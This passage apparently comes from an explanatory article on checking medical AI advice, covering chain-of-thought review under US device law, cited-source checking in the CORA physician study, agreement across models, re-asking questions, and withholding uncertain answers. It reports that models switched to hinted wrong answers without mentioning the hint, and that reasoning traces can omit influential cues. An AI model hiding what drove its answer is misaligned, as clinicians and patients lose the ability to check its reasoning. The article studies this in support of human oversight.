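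The gap between the models' scores and the users' scores shows that much of the difficulty came from the conversation. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers inspected 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. If someone leaves out a symptom, a chain of thought can be sound for the case as described but wrong for the person. Asking about the missing symptom would help such a user more than explaining the conclusion at greater length.

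### Could a chain of thought satisfy US device law?

How well clinicians can check a model's reasoning can also affect whether US law regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations when making a decision about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exclusion in 2026, but guidance only explains how the agency interprets the law and can't remove this condition.

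Whether a chain of thought could count as this basis depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, the reasoning doesn't need to be faithful. Suppose a model recommends treating the baby with the rash for Kawasaki disease and cites the long fever. A paediatrician can see that the fever ended before the rash appeared and that the examination found none of the other typical signs, then reject the recommendation without knowing what led to it. If "basis" means whatever produced the recommendation, a chain that omits an influential hint doesn't count, and a clinician can't tell that the hint is missing.

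The first meaning fits the law's purpose better, since it lets a professional reach their own conclusion. Even then, a chain of thought on its own is a weak basis for review, because it may leave out findings that point to another disease and often states medical facts without a source. Beyond an explanation of each answer, the FDA's earlier guidance, from 2022, recommended that developers describe the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, and tell the user when relevant patient information is missing.

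Some software can't qualify for the exclusion, however well it explains its reasoning. The exclusion covers recommendations to health professionals, so a symptom checker for patients can't qualify. Nor can software that analyses medical images, such as a tool like the one in the radiology trial.

Clinicians often can't read the full reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally shown users either a summary of a reasoning model's trace or only its response. In tests with misleading cues, open models disclosed the cue more often in their full traces than in their visible responses. The text clinicians can review may therefore be less informative than the full trace.

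### Checking the cited sources

A reader can check a cited source without knowing how the model reached its answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studies how physicians use such sources. Its system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it used.

In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, but no written reasoning. They marked whether each passage supported the answer and could change their own. CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an open model.

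Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. A lack of supportive citations was a useful warning sign. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the reviewing physicians found at least one supportive passage, and on 65.8% when they didn't. But perceived support also made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers.

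| Physician's view of the passages | Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the correct answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

After finding a supportive passage, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be true and relevant without establishing the answer. For the baby with the rash, a textbook passage saying that Kawasaki disease causes fever in young children would seem to support that diagnosis, but roseola also causes fever in young children. A reader should look for a passage that distinguishes the diagnosis from its closest alternative.

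The figures for CORA's wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found it convincing may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group without citations, so some of the overall gain could have come from giving physicians a second look at each question.

Citations also depend on the search finding useful evidence. CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45.5% of the 4,855 questions in its benchmark, and the physicians' questions all came from that group. The study therefore can't show how well citations work when the evidence is insufficient, which is when a doctor may most need help.

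### Comparing answers from several runs or models

Another check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In early tests on exam questions, the share of runs that gave an answer was a fairly good estimate of the chance that it was correct, but a model can give the same wrong answer in nearly every run. Agreement between different models may be more informative, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

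*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a version of this on 72 physicians trained in using AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families.

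The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together, so the traffic light's own effect is unknown. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate it green.

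### Asking again with the question changed

A user can also change the question and see whether the answer changes as it should. This works best with a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's own guess. In Afolabi and colleagues' test of wrong hints, the three models switched from their original answer to the hinted one on 72% to 82% of questions. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, but a user who had included it could have exposed most of these switches by asking again in a new conversation without it.

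The result of changing a medical finding is harder to interpret. In the same researchers' experiment with hidden quotations, removing one finding seldom changed the answer, which is often reasonable when other clues remain. The check is more useful when the user knows that the change should reverse the answer, as when "acute" mountain sickness becomes "chronic". Doctors can often think of such a change, but patients usually can't.

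A changed answer also needs careful interpretation, because a model's answer can vary between runs even when the question stays the same. Repeating the original question a few times shows how much it varies. None of the trials above measured whether doctors or patients catch more errors by asking again.

### Withholding uncertain answers

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Withholding helps because a wrong answer can draw a doctor away from a correct one. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the model is right and how readers respond to it. Suppose the model is right with probability m and the physician, working alone, with probability p. Let r be the chance that a physician who is wrong adopts correct advice, and d the chance that one who is right gives way to wrong advice. If their errors are independent, showing the answer changes the physician's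 accuracy by

m(1 − p)r − (1 − m)pd

In the CORA study, p was 70.8%, r was 64.3% and d was 35.4%. With these figures, showing an answer helps on average if it has more than about a 57% chance of being correct. CORA was right on about 86% of the eligible questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 13 points on them, close to the 11.8 points the researchers observed.

Applying such a threshold requires a good estimate of m for each question. Vote shares can provide a rough estimate. Withholding the answers with the least agreement made Flan-PaLM more accurate on the rest, but it also withheld many correct answers. Letting the model decide whether to answer is less promising, since even GPT-5.2 Pro usually failed to point out when an exam question was flawed.

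The 57% threshold also applies only if all errors are equally serious. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as missing a correct one, the threshold rises to about 87%. It would probably be higher still for questions that are hard for both the model and the physician, because an unsure physician is less likely to recognise a wrong answer.
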